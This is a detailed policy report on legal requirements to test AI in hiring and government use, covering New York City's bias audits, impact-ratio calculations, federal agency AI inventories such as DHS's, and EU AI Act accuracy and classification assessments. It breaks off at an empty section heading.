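The exception doesn't explicitly require a test. An earlier draft did, by making the exception conditional on an evaluation of the technology and on safeguards for accuracy and non-discrimination. Under the final wording, the exception depends on whether the program works for its purpose and doesn't discriminate. An employer that never tested its program might still qualify, but it would have trouble proving this to the agency. A careful employer should therefore test for accuracy as well as fairness, because a program that picked applicants at random would treat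 groups equally without working for its purpose.

### Bias testing as evidence in California

California's Civil Rights Council writes the state's employment discrimination rules. Its regulations, in effect since October 2025, clarify that employers can be liable for discrimination through automated systems. They cover systems that only assist a human decision, so an employer can avoid the privacy rules by having recruiters review every score and still fall under the employment rules.

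In a discrimination case, an employer's anti-bias testing is relevant evidence, and so is a lack of testing. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep the data from their automated decision systems for at least four years, and a claimant's expert can analyse it.

Suppose two employers used the same hiring program and now face similar discrimination claims. The first had compared results for 5,000 recent applicants, found that the program marked people down for career breaks, and had the vendor fix it. The second had relied on a three-year-old report from the vendor. Neither broke a duty to test, because they had none, but the first has much better evidence that it tried to prevent discrimination.

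California's rule makes liability less of a deterrent to testing, because claimants can also use the absence of a test against an employer, but it doesn't remove the deterrent. An employer that finds a large gap and does nothing may well be in a worse position than one that never tested, so testing appeals mainly to employers willing to act on the results.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers and employment agencies that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent bias audit of each tool and publish a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

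The auditor can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either, though it may accept a fee for the audit. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's final rule interprets this narrowly. The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. The same program can therefore be subject to different laws depending on how a recruiter uses it:

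| How the employer uses the program | California privacy rules | Colorado's 2027 act | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects applicants and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter nearly always follows the score without reading the application | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reads everything and gives the score less weight than experience | Not covered | Presumed covered if the decision matches the score, under the October draft | Not covered |
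| It summarises applications without scoring or ranking them | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Not covered |

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and then its impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

If 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women advance to an interview, the selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. The men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1. The women's is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which means a woman is three-quarters as likely to advance as a man.

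Besides the rates and ratios, the published summary must give the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. A ratio is hard to trust if half the applicants didn't state their ethnicity. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule doesn't cover age or disability.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.75 but doesn't set a pass mark.

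For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a program scores 200 men and 200 women, and 104 men (52%) and 96 women (48%) are above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.92 for women. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, 28 men (14%) and 12 women (6%), the ratio for interviews is 0.43, which the audit would not show.

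The audit also doesn't measure whether the program chooses good employees. A program that rejected most of the qualified applicants in every group could have perfect impact ratios. California's hiring exception is stricter on this point because it requires the employer's technology to work.

### The four-fifths guideline

Readers of these summaries often compare the impact ratio with 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. If 48 women had advanced instead of 45, their rate would have been 32% and the ratio exactly 0.8.

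A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove that a tool is illegal. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on employment discrimination, an employer can defend a practice that affects one group much more than another by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can then try to show that the employer refused to adopt an equally good alternative with less effect on the group. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that a tool is legal either.

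One reason for caution is that the gap could be due to chance. With 200 men and 150 women, a tool that treated the sexes equally would still produce a gap of 10 points or more about 5% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If a larger employer advanced 800 of 2,000 men (40%) and 510 of 1,500 women (34%), the ratio would be 0.85, which is above four-fifths, but a gap that large would almost never occur by chance in a sample of that size. The guidelines let agencies disregard a low ratio based on small numbers and act on a smaller difference that is statistically and practically significant.

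The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. A gap of 10 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.75 when the selection rates are 40% and 30%, but 0.89 when they are 90% and 80%. Only the first ratio falls below the guideline, though in both cases the tool selects 10 fewer people per hundred from the group with the lower rate.

The guideline influences federal enforcement much less than it did a few years ago. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published a document explaining how to apply the guideline to hiring software, but it removed the document in January 2025. After President Trump's order against disparate impact that April, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on that doctrine by the end of September.

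Title VII still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, so applicants can sue employers directly, and courts can consider the four-fifths comparison along with statistical tests. But an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, now has little reason to expect a federal investigation, and a rejected applicant rarely has the data to calculate the ratio. New York City's published summaries could provide some of that data.

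### Whether other state rules compel a test

Neither Illinois's ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment nor Texas's 2025 AI law requires testing. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which began to apply in October 2026, doesn't appear to require it either, judging by Mills's account of the duties it imposes.

Colorado requires life, car and health insurers that use outside consumer data, or algorithms based on such data, to check for unfair discrimination and document the tests and results. SB 26-189 treats insurers subject to the state's insurance-algorithm law as already compliant in their insurance business. From January, a Colorado insurer may therefore have to test the model that prices its policies, while a bank will have to notify applicants about its lending model but not test it.

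## What public records show about compliance

Few rules on evaluating AI produce public records that outsiders can count. The main exceptions are New York City's hiring law, which requires employers to publish their audits, and the federal rules that require agencies to list their AI systems every year.

### How many employers published an audit

New York City keeps no central list of the bias audits that Local Law 144 requires, so counting them means searching employers' websites. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search for audits and applicant notices from 391 employers. The students searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found.

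| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The researchers drew the sample at random from a list of mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

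The documents were hard to find even for trained searchers. Students who gave up on finding an audit had clicked through an average of 19 pages, and fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits were audits.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, which depends on how much weight recruiters give the tool's output. Outsiders can't see that. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

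Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't find an employer's audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. The employer might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the law, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it has kept private or posted somewhere hard to find. The emails revealed two audits that the students had missed.

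This means nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the study. The rate was 5% if all 267 employers with openings in the city used covered tools, and 100% if only the 14 that published audits used them. Even 14 may overstate the number of covered employers, because some companies publish audits they don't think they need. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

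The published audit results look good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Employers had left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

The tools might be that even-handed, but it seems more likely that employers with bad results tend not to publish them. Before the study began, one employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market fall below the threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Those clients may have been acting on legal advice, since a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fines under the city's law, which come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing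 violation.

Selective publication can easily produce figures like these. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 50 get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the other 50 publish their audits, but only one of those below 0.8 does, 20 of the 21 public audits (95%) will show a ratio of at least 0.8.

### The state's check on the city

The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper.

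The 17 problems were only potential ones, and a company could have had several, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the gap between the two counts is too wide to explain by differences of judgement, especially as the department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the consultants Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so they weren't a random sample. The department was checking companies that outsiders had already looked into, and employers that had published nothing probably got less attention.

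The city mostly relies on complaints to find violations. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These interviews and demonstrations could help more than reading published audits carefully, because an inspector who sees how recruiters use a score can judge whether the law covers the tool.

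### Counting tests across federal agencies

Federal agencies have to disclose more than New York employers do. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to submit an inventory of its AI uses by 22 December 2025. The inventory had to include pilots, retired systems and systems still in development, as well as AI bought from vendors.

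The combined list covers 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, of which agencies classed 445 (12%) as high-impact, according to GovExec (2026). OMB last updated it on 14 April 2026, 11 days after the deadline for adopting the minimum practices. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a page on a little-known data website, counts what agencies reported about each practice for the 445 high-impact uses:

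| Minimum practice | In place | In progress | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 (10%) | 82 (18%) | 318 (71%) |
| Impact assessment | 37 (8%) | 91 (20%) | 317 (71%) |
| Independent review | 37 (8%) | 90 (20%) | 318 (71%) |
| Monitoring | 40 (9%) | 87 (20%) | 318 (71%) |

These figures don't show that agencies failed to test 90% of their high-impact systems. Some of the 318 uses with no answer may not have needed a test yet, since FedScoop reports that most federal AI uses of all kinds are still pilots or in development. AI Analytics also had to sort answers that agencies wrote in their own words, and it isn't clear whether its count includes corrections made after April.

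The 82 uses with tests in progress are more informative, because if an agency was already using one of these systems after 3 April without a waiver or a pilot exemption, it was breaking the rules by its own account. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that several parts of the Justice Department had not completed their required assessments but described the work as under way.

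Nobody seems to have counted waivers across agencies since the deadline. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the compliance plans of four agencies. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had granted any waivers, while the Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington expected to grant none. Agencies published most of these plans in autumn 2025, so the plans can't show what happened when the deadline arrived.

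Waivers could become more important at DHS. According to Wilkinson (2026), *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, the department adopted a policy in October 2026 that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including a ban on a particular use. The White House memorandum allows waivers only for the minimum practices.

### Homeland Security's changing inventory

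DHS's AI inventory is unusually detailed, which makes its gaps easier to see. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that another 46 belonged to categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but DHS had decided that they weren't. DHS had therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 uses that were either high-impact or presumed to be.

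DHS used some of the systems that it did class as high-impact before it had finished evaluating them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, in May 2025. Eight months later it hadn't finished the impact assessment, identified the app's potential impacts or set up an appeal process. ICE also began scoring job applicants with a CV-screening tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 before it had finished the tool's pre-deployment tests.

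DHS published a revised inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. It had filled in most of the missing answers about safeguards, but had also reclassified several systems. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes such as these:

| System | Change | DHS's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity app for travellers | No longer high-impact; answers about safeguards deleted | None |
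| Search tool for visa records | No longer high-impact | Its output isn't a principal basis for any decision |
| ICE licence-plate reader | Moved back to a pilot; answers about safeguards deleted | None |
| Airport-screening tool called Answer Engine | Now high-impact | None, but the entry describes safeguards |

The licence-plate reader had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt, so the new label may have removed a duty that ICE hadn't met. ICE's earlier answers about safeguards were all "in-progress". ICE also retired the CV-screening tool about six months after starting to use it. The inventory doesn't show whether tests had found a problem.

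The main dispute about classification is over what counts as a principal basis for a decision. DHS argues that a surveillance tower on the border isn't high-impact because its AI "merely alerts" agents to people, vehicles or animals. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) objects that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

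Froude, an analyst at the campaign group Democracy Forward, argues persuasively about the tower, because an agent who can check an alert still can't check the people the system failed to detect. Froude also argues more broadly that people can't review an AI output independently once they have seen it. That goes too far, because almost any AI that informs an important decision would then be high-impact, and the words "principal basis" would exclude very little.

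DHS has also changed how it classifies similar systems. An earlier Just Security article criticised DHS for deciding that a real-time translation tool, then in development at ICE, did not affect people's rights. The 2026 inventory classifies what appears to be the same tool as high-impact. The January version described the tool as still in development, but the July version shows that ICE had been using it in immigration interviews since June 2025.

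### Two verdicts on the same inventory

In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DHS inventory contained the required information. Eight months later, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in a Just Security analysis, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

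The two verdicts can be reconciled because GAO checked whether the information was there, and an entry that describes an impact assessment as unfinished can pass that check. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) summarises the later analysis as a complaint that the public can't judge the risks and effects of particular systems from the inventory. GAO also finished its review before DHS deleted answers in July.

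An inventory may also leave out whole systems. An earlier audit by the DHS inspector general, also reported by EconoTimes, found that the department's internal list included 66 AI uses that the department had kept out of its public reporting without formal justification. GAO once found the opposite error when it examined the two cybersecurity entries in the public inventory, one of which wasn't AI.

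These problems predate the current rules. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that 90% of entries in the 2024 inventory had no answers to three questions about harmful effects, differences between demographic groups and appeals. The Biden administration's stricter memorandum was in force at the time, so stricter wording alone didn't produce a fuller record.

### The Small Business Administration's missing pilot

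Inspectors general can interview staff and read internal files, so they can find systems that don't appear on public lists. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, reported that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI and hadn't convened its AI governance board. The SBA had published its first inventory in March, two months late.

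The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

The model is at least one principal basis for deciding which borrowers are investigated, though the managers could argue that investigators would make the final decision. If the model picks 500 loans out of 100,000 for investigation, the other 99,500 borrowers face no inquiry. However, the SBA may not have broken the testing rules if the pilot exemption applied.

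Leaving the pilot out of the inventory may not have been a breach either. The pilot is probably covered by the $300,000 contract that the SBA signed with Palantir, a data-analysis company, in January 2026, after the December deadline for the 2025 inventory. However, agencies were also supposed to list systems they were still acquiring. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which included improving how it lists AI uses and identifies high-impact ones.

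### Reports on general-purpose models

No one yet appears to have systematically counted the reports that California's SB 53 requires for new frontier models, and the best-known reviews of developers' disclosures date from 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 found that three of seven companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. In December 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

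These scores don't measure legal compliance. The transparency index covers subjects such as energy use, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose. A developer could also lose marks for secrecy about its training data and still publish a good account of its safety tests.

A count under SB 53 would run into the same difficulty as the search for New York audits. The law covers only models above a computing threshold, and the transparency index found that companies were especially secretive about training compute. If a developer publishes no report, outsiders may not know whether it broke the law or its model fell below the threshold.

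The timing of disclosure is easier to check. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, with its first safety results, about three weeks later. SB 53 wasn't in force then, but a researcher could now compare the release date with the disclosure date for every model it covers.

The EU's AI Office could compare the Model Reports that developers send it under the Code of Practice, but outsiders see summaries at most.

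### Why the EU has no record for high-risk systems

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so a vendor that hasn't registered its hiring tool isn't breaking any rule. A count of published test results would therefore measure only voluntary disclosure.

The EU database should eventually make some gaps easier to interpret than they are in New York City, where an employer files nothing if it decides the law doesn't cover its tool. EU providers must register even the systems they exempt under Article 6(3), so researchers could count the vendors of CV-screening software that claim an exemption, as they can count the 46 uses that DHS exempted.

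The database will still omit some systems. Vendors won't register a product that they think has no listed use at all, or one that they keep selling unchanged from before the deadline. Systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift, don't have to be registered in the database.

### Tests that stay private

Even a complete public record may not show whether the tests were any good. The inventory entry for Mobile Fortify, as revised in June 2026, stated that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". According to EconoTimes, the entry gave no monitoring results or error rate. ICE's entry also stated that the agency doesn't test or evaluate the matching models itself because another part of DHS runs them.

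Suppose one agency tests a face-matching tool on 40 photographs and finds no mistakes, while another tests a similar tool on 4,000 and finds 40 mistakes. The first tool's true error rate could be as high as 7%, while the second's is almost certainly close to 1%. Both agencies could truthfully report in the inventory that they had tested their tools before deployment, and a reader couldn't tell the two tests apart.

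New York's audits contain numbers, but these can be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also exclude some past data if the summary discloses this. If a vendor corrected its tool in June, an audit of applicants from July onwards could show a much smaller gap between groups than an audit of the whole year's applicants.

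Better evidence about the tests often exists but isn't public. The Labor Department, for example, has a form for assessing the impact of its AI uses, but Langevin found that the assessment itself did not appear to be public. An inspector general could ask to see completed forms and the test results behind them. Nobody has a comparable routine right to see such records from most private employers in the United States.

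## How organisations read their duties, from interviews, surveys and trial assessments

Public records rarely show why an organisation decided that a law didn't apply to it, or why it thought its tests were good enough. Researchers have looked for those reasons in interviews, surveys and trial assessments. Most of the studies are small, and several come from organisations with a stake in the answer.

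### What auditors in New York described

The most detailed interviews concern New York City's hiring law. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on 15 interviews with 17 auditors and other experts, held between July 2023 and January 2024, roughly the first six months of enforcement. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined. The lead researcher works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the city's draft rules, so they weren't neutral. Most interviewees were auditors, so much of what the study reports about employers and vendors is second-hand.

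Employers often had to settle first whether the law applied to them. One interviewee said clients began by asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and rejected applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow definition. The public comments on the last draft are consistent with this account. Vendors and hiring platforms generally called the law too broad, while civil society groups wanted to delete the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to exempt themselves.

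Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law binds employers, but the vendor often holds the records of how its tool scored people. Auditors described confidentiality agreements that blocked access, and one auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Some clients shared very little until the first results showed a problem, and then gave full access.

Missing data on sex and ethnicity caused worse errors. Some clients believed a tool couldn't be biased if they had never collected such data. Auditors said people in the field still guess applicants' ethnicity or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. If an analyst makes the same assumption about the people selected, the impact ratio will be 1 whatever the tool does.

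Auditors also disagreed about what their job was. Some prepared clients' data for an audit, some calculated the ratios, some advised on how to fix a bad result, and some certified other people's audits. Two pointed out that the US law on company accounts bars auditors from selling certain other services to the same client. Another said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. In a few early cases, another department of the employer did the audit, which the city's independence rule doesn't allow.

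The law sets the formula but doesn't define what counts as enough testing. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole decision process around it. Suppose a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, and recruiters then adjust the selections so that the final rates are 38% for men and 36% for women. The impact ratio is 0.75 for the tool and 0.95 for the whole process.

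Nine interviewees brought up the four-fifths guideline, which the law doesn't mention. They considered it a flawed target but had to address it because clients wanted to know whether they were above 0.8. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, treats impact ratios as a minimum and argues that numbers alone can't capture how a biased tool affects people. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list impact ratios and data reliability among the problems they met. They work for Eticas, which developed software for these audits. Both groups could gain from a wider definition of an audit, but their criticism fits what the interviewees described.

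Some interviewees were more positive. One auditor compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made. Others said an audit gave companies a reason to write down how their AI worked, often for the first time, and let other staff have a say in it.

There is less interview evidence from Europe. For its report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. They were generally familiar with data protection but often had no systematic way of assessing effects on other rights. The Act's high-risk duties didn't apply yet, so the interviews show the organisations' existing habits, which may change once they face penalties.

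### Sorting systems into the Act's classes

European companies have to decide whether they are covered too, and the best evidence on how they do it comes from one company with more than 100,000 employees. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a web tool that leads users through the Act's classification rules, and asked employees to apply it to AI systems they worked on. The researchers don't name the company. All three are affiliated with Siemens, the German engineering group.

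In the first round, 11 people used the tool under observation. Another 67 then used it alone, and their use was logged. The systems in the first round included software that searches train camera footage for fights and software that estimates the voltage in local electricity grids.

Several legal terms confused people, especially "safety component", which the Act defines differently from the EU's machinery law. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could misclassify a system without noticing. Users also had to know whether any of 20 product laws required an outside assessment of their product, which takes detailed knowledge of each law. In the second round, 21 of the 67 people (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about product laws.

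The 31% figure covers people who noticed a difficulty, so it doesn't show how many systems were hard to classify. Some of the mistakes came from people who noticed no difficulty. When asked whether their system did anything the Act prohibits, several first-round participants considered how somebody might misuse it instead of what it was for, and answered wrongly. Others who were unsure chose an answer and carried on.

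In 2023, appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, sorted 106 business systems using a draft of the EU AI Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and couldn't decide on the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The final text and later guidance have probably settled some of the unclear cases, so the 40% figure is probably out of date.

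Schnitzer and colleagues collected their data before the Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, and long before the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. Both changes should help, but a company still has to work out what would happen if its software failed. For the voltage software, that might depend on whether anyone switches off part of the grid because of its estimates.

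A specialist's help would solve many of these problems. Participants rated access to a specialist very highly, but only six of the 67 clicked on the expert's contact details. Examples and definitions were much more popular, which is a good argument for an official catalogue of classified systems.

Companies without a legal department may turn to online compliance checkers, which *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes as an economical response to the difficulty of complying. These checkers are useful for a first look, but a ten-minute questionnaire seems a weak basis for deciding that a product needs no tests if the wording of a question can mislead engineers who have taken a tutorial.

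### Surveys of readiness and the response to the delay

There is little survey evidence on whether companies are ready. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports on readiness from a survey of 15 professionals, of whom 11 were working on projects affected by the Act and five in high-risk contexts. A third of the respondents worked in research. They were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the share working on affected projects could plausibly be anywhere between 45% and 92%. The survey also asked whether people would accept AI tools for checking legal requirements. Fifteen specialists are a reasonable group to ask about that, but their answers can't show how many European companies have begun testing.

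Evidence on how companies responded to the postponement is mostly anecdotal. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) describes banks as relieved, though they still had to disclose chatbot use to customers from August. *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* (PYMNTS, 2026) also stresses that the transparency rules became enforceable on 2 August. Those rules don't require banks to test the models that score their loan applicants.

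*Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, an opinion piece by Sheeran (2026), makes a more optimistic case. Its claim is plausible up to a point for banks, because they already have to validate the models they use to calculate how much capital to hold. A bank that regularly compares predicted defaults with actual ones has much of the evidence it needs on accuracy, though not necessarily on fairness.

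No large survey seems to have measured what companies did with the extra 16 months. Companies that welcomed the delay could have used it either to run better tests or to move staff to other projects.

### Turning the Act into a list of checks

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) also tried to work out what a full assessment would involve. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, they divide the high-risk duties into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. They work at public research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, with support from an EU project, a Swedish government research grant and the two countries' AI Factories, which help companies develop and test AI. They expect AI Factories to play a growing part in testing, so the work's supporters have some interest in the conclusion.

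It labels each activity as either a control, such as a procedure or a record, or a test of how something performs. There are 53 controls and 13 tests. Five of the tests concern robustness and accuracy, and only one compares results between protected groups. Another checks whether data are encrypted.

One fairness test could take longer than preparing ten records, so a 4-to-1 ratio doesn't mean that 80% of the work is paperwork. The list also includes items the Act doesn't require of every provider, such as an independent ethics committee. But a company could complete most of the list without learning how often its system makes mistakes.

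The researchers tried the list on software that Scania, a Swedish truck maker, is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. One entry links the Act's robustness requirement to a sub-requirement to withstand attacks, and then to a test in which engineers feed the software artificial attacks, including manipulated timing messages. As evidence, the company stores a log of the results with the version of the model it tested. For fairness, the team balanced the types of attack in the data, which is sensible engineering but has little to do with discrimination.

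The case is still in progress, and the paper mixes tests the team has run with steps it recommends, and gives no detection rate. It also classes the software as high-risk, although road vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. The example is therefore more useful as a guide to organising evidence than as a guide to Scania's legal duties.

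### From "appropriate accuracy" to a test report

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that the Act leaves largely to the provider: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what result is good enough.

Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always output "no cancer" could be right for about 99.8% of the general population without ever finding a case. In the Act, "accuracy" means more than this percentage. The Commission has explained it as the system's ability to do the task it was designed for.

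Suppose a company makes an app that tells people whether to see a dermatologist about a mole. It tests two versions on 2,000 photographs, 200 of which show melanomas:

| | Cautious version | Selective version |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 190 of 200 (95%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Harmless moles flagged | 360 of 1,800 (20%) | 90 of 1,800 (5%) |
| Correct answers overall | 81.5% | 94% |

The selective version scores much higher on overall accuracy, even though it misses 30 melanomas instead of 10, while the cautious version scores higher on the share of melanomas found. The Act requires the company to explain its choice of metric but permits either one if the explanation is sound.

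The company could also combine the two kinds of error into one score. Let *U* be the number of false alarms that it considers as bad as one missed melanoma. The total harm is then:

harm = false alarms + *U* × missed melanomas

This comes to 360 + 10*U* for the cautious version and 90 + 30*U* for the selective one, so the cautious version is better if *U* is more than 13.5. *U* depends on how the company weighs an avoidable death against unnecessary appointments and anxiety, so nobody can calculate it from the photographs. Some ethicists would object to putting the two on one scale.

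The result also depends on how common melanomas are in the test data. A tenth of the photographs show melanomas, but among the app's users the share might be only one in a hundred. For every 10,000 moles, the cautious version would then miss 5 melanomas and raise 1,980 false alarms, while the selective version would miss 15 and raise 495. The cautious version would be better only if *U* were more than 148.5. A company that set *U* at 50 would therefore choose the cautious version based on its test photographs, but the selective version based on its expected users.

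Results for particular groups are less certain. If 20 of the 200 melanomas were on dark skin and the cautious version found 17 of them, its success rate for that group would be 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 62%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that a developer who balances test data separately by sex and ethnicity may still include too few Black women to notice a problem.

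Finally, the company has to decide how well the app must perform. The cautious version passes, even after allowing for chance, if the app must find 90% of melanomas overall, but it fails if the app must find 90% for every skin type. The standard should also depend on the app's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do at least as well as a dermatologist, while software that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer might be useful with a lower score.

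| Choice left to the company | One defensible decision | Another defensible decision | Evidence for the technical file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of melanomas found | A score that also counts false alarms | The metric and why it suits the app |
| Balance between errors | Separate limits for each error | One combined score | The weights or limits, with reasons |
| Test data | Patients at skin clinics | A sample of likely users | Where the photographs came from and whom they show |
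| Allowance for chance | The measured rate must pass | The lowest plausible rate must pass | The number of cases and the range of uncertainty |
| Pass mark | 90% overall | 90% for every skin type | The threshold, its date and the signed test report |

Five choices with two options each already give 32 possible tests, and the same app would pass some and fail others. An outside assessor would normally review a medical app of this kind and could question these choices. Providers assess hiring tools themselves, so the file might be the only place where anyone explains the choices.

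Group figures also don't show how a tool will treat a particular individual. Two versions of a hiring tool can each be right about 90% of applicants and disagree about up to 20% of them, so whether a person gets an interview may depend on which version the company happened to choose. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring this disagreement, because the Act's documentation rules refer to accuracy for "specific persons" as well as groups.

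### A recruitment system built on someone else's model

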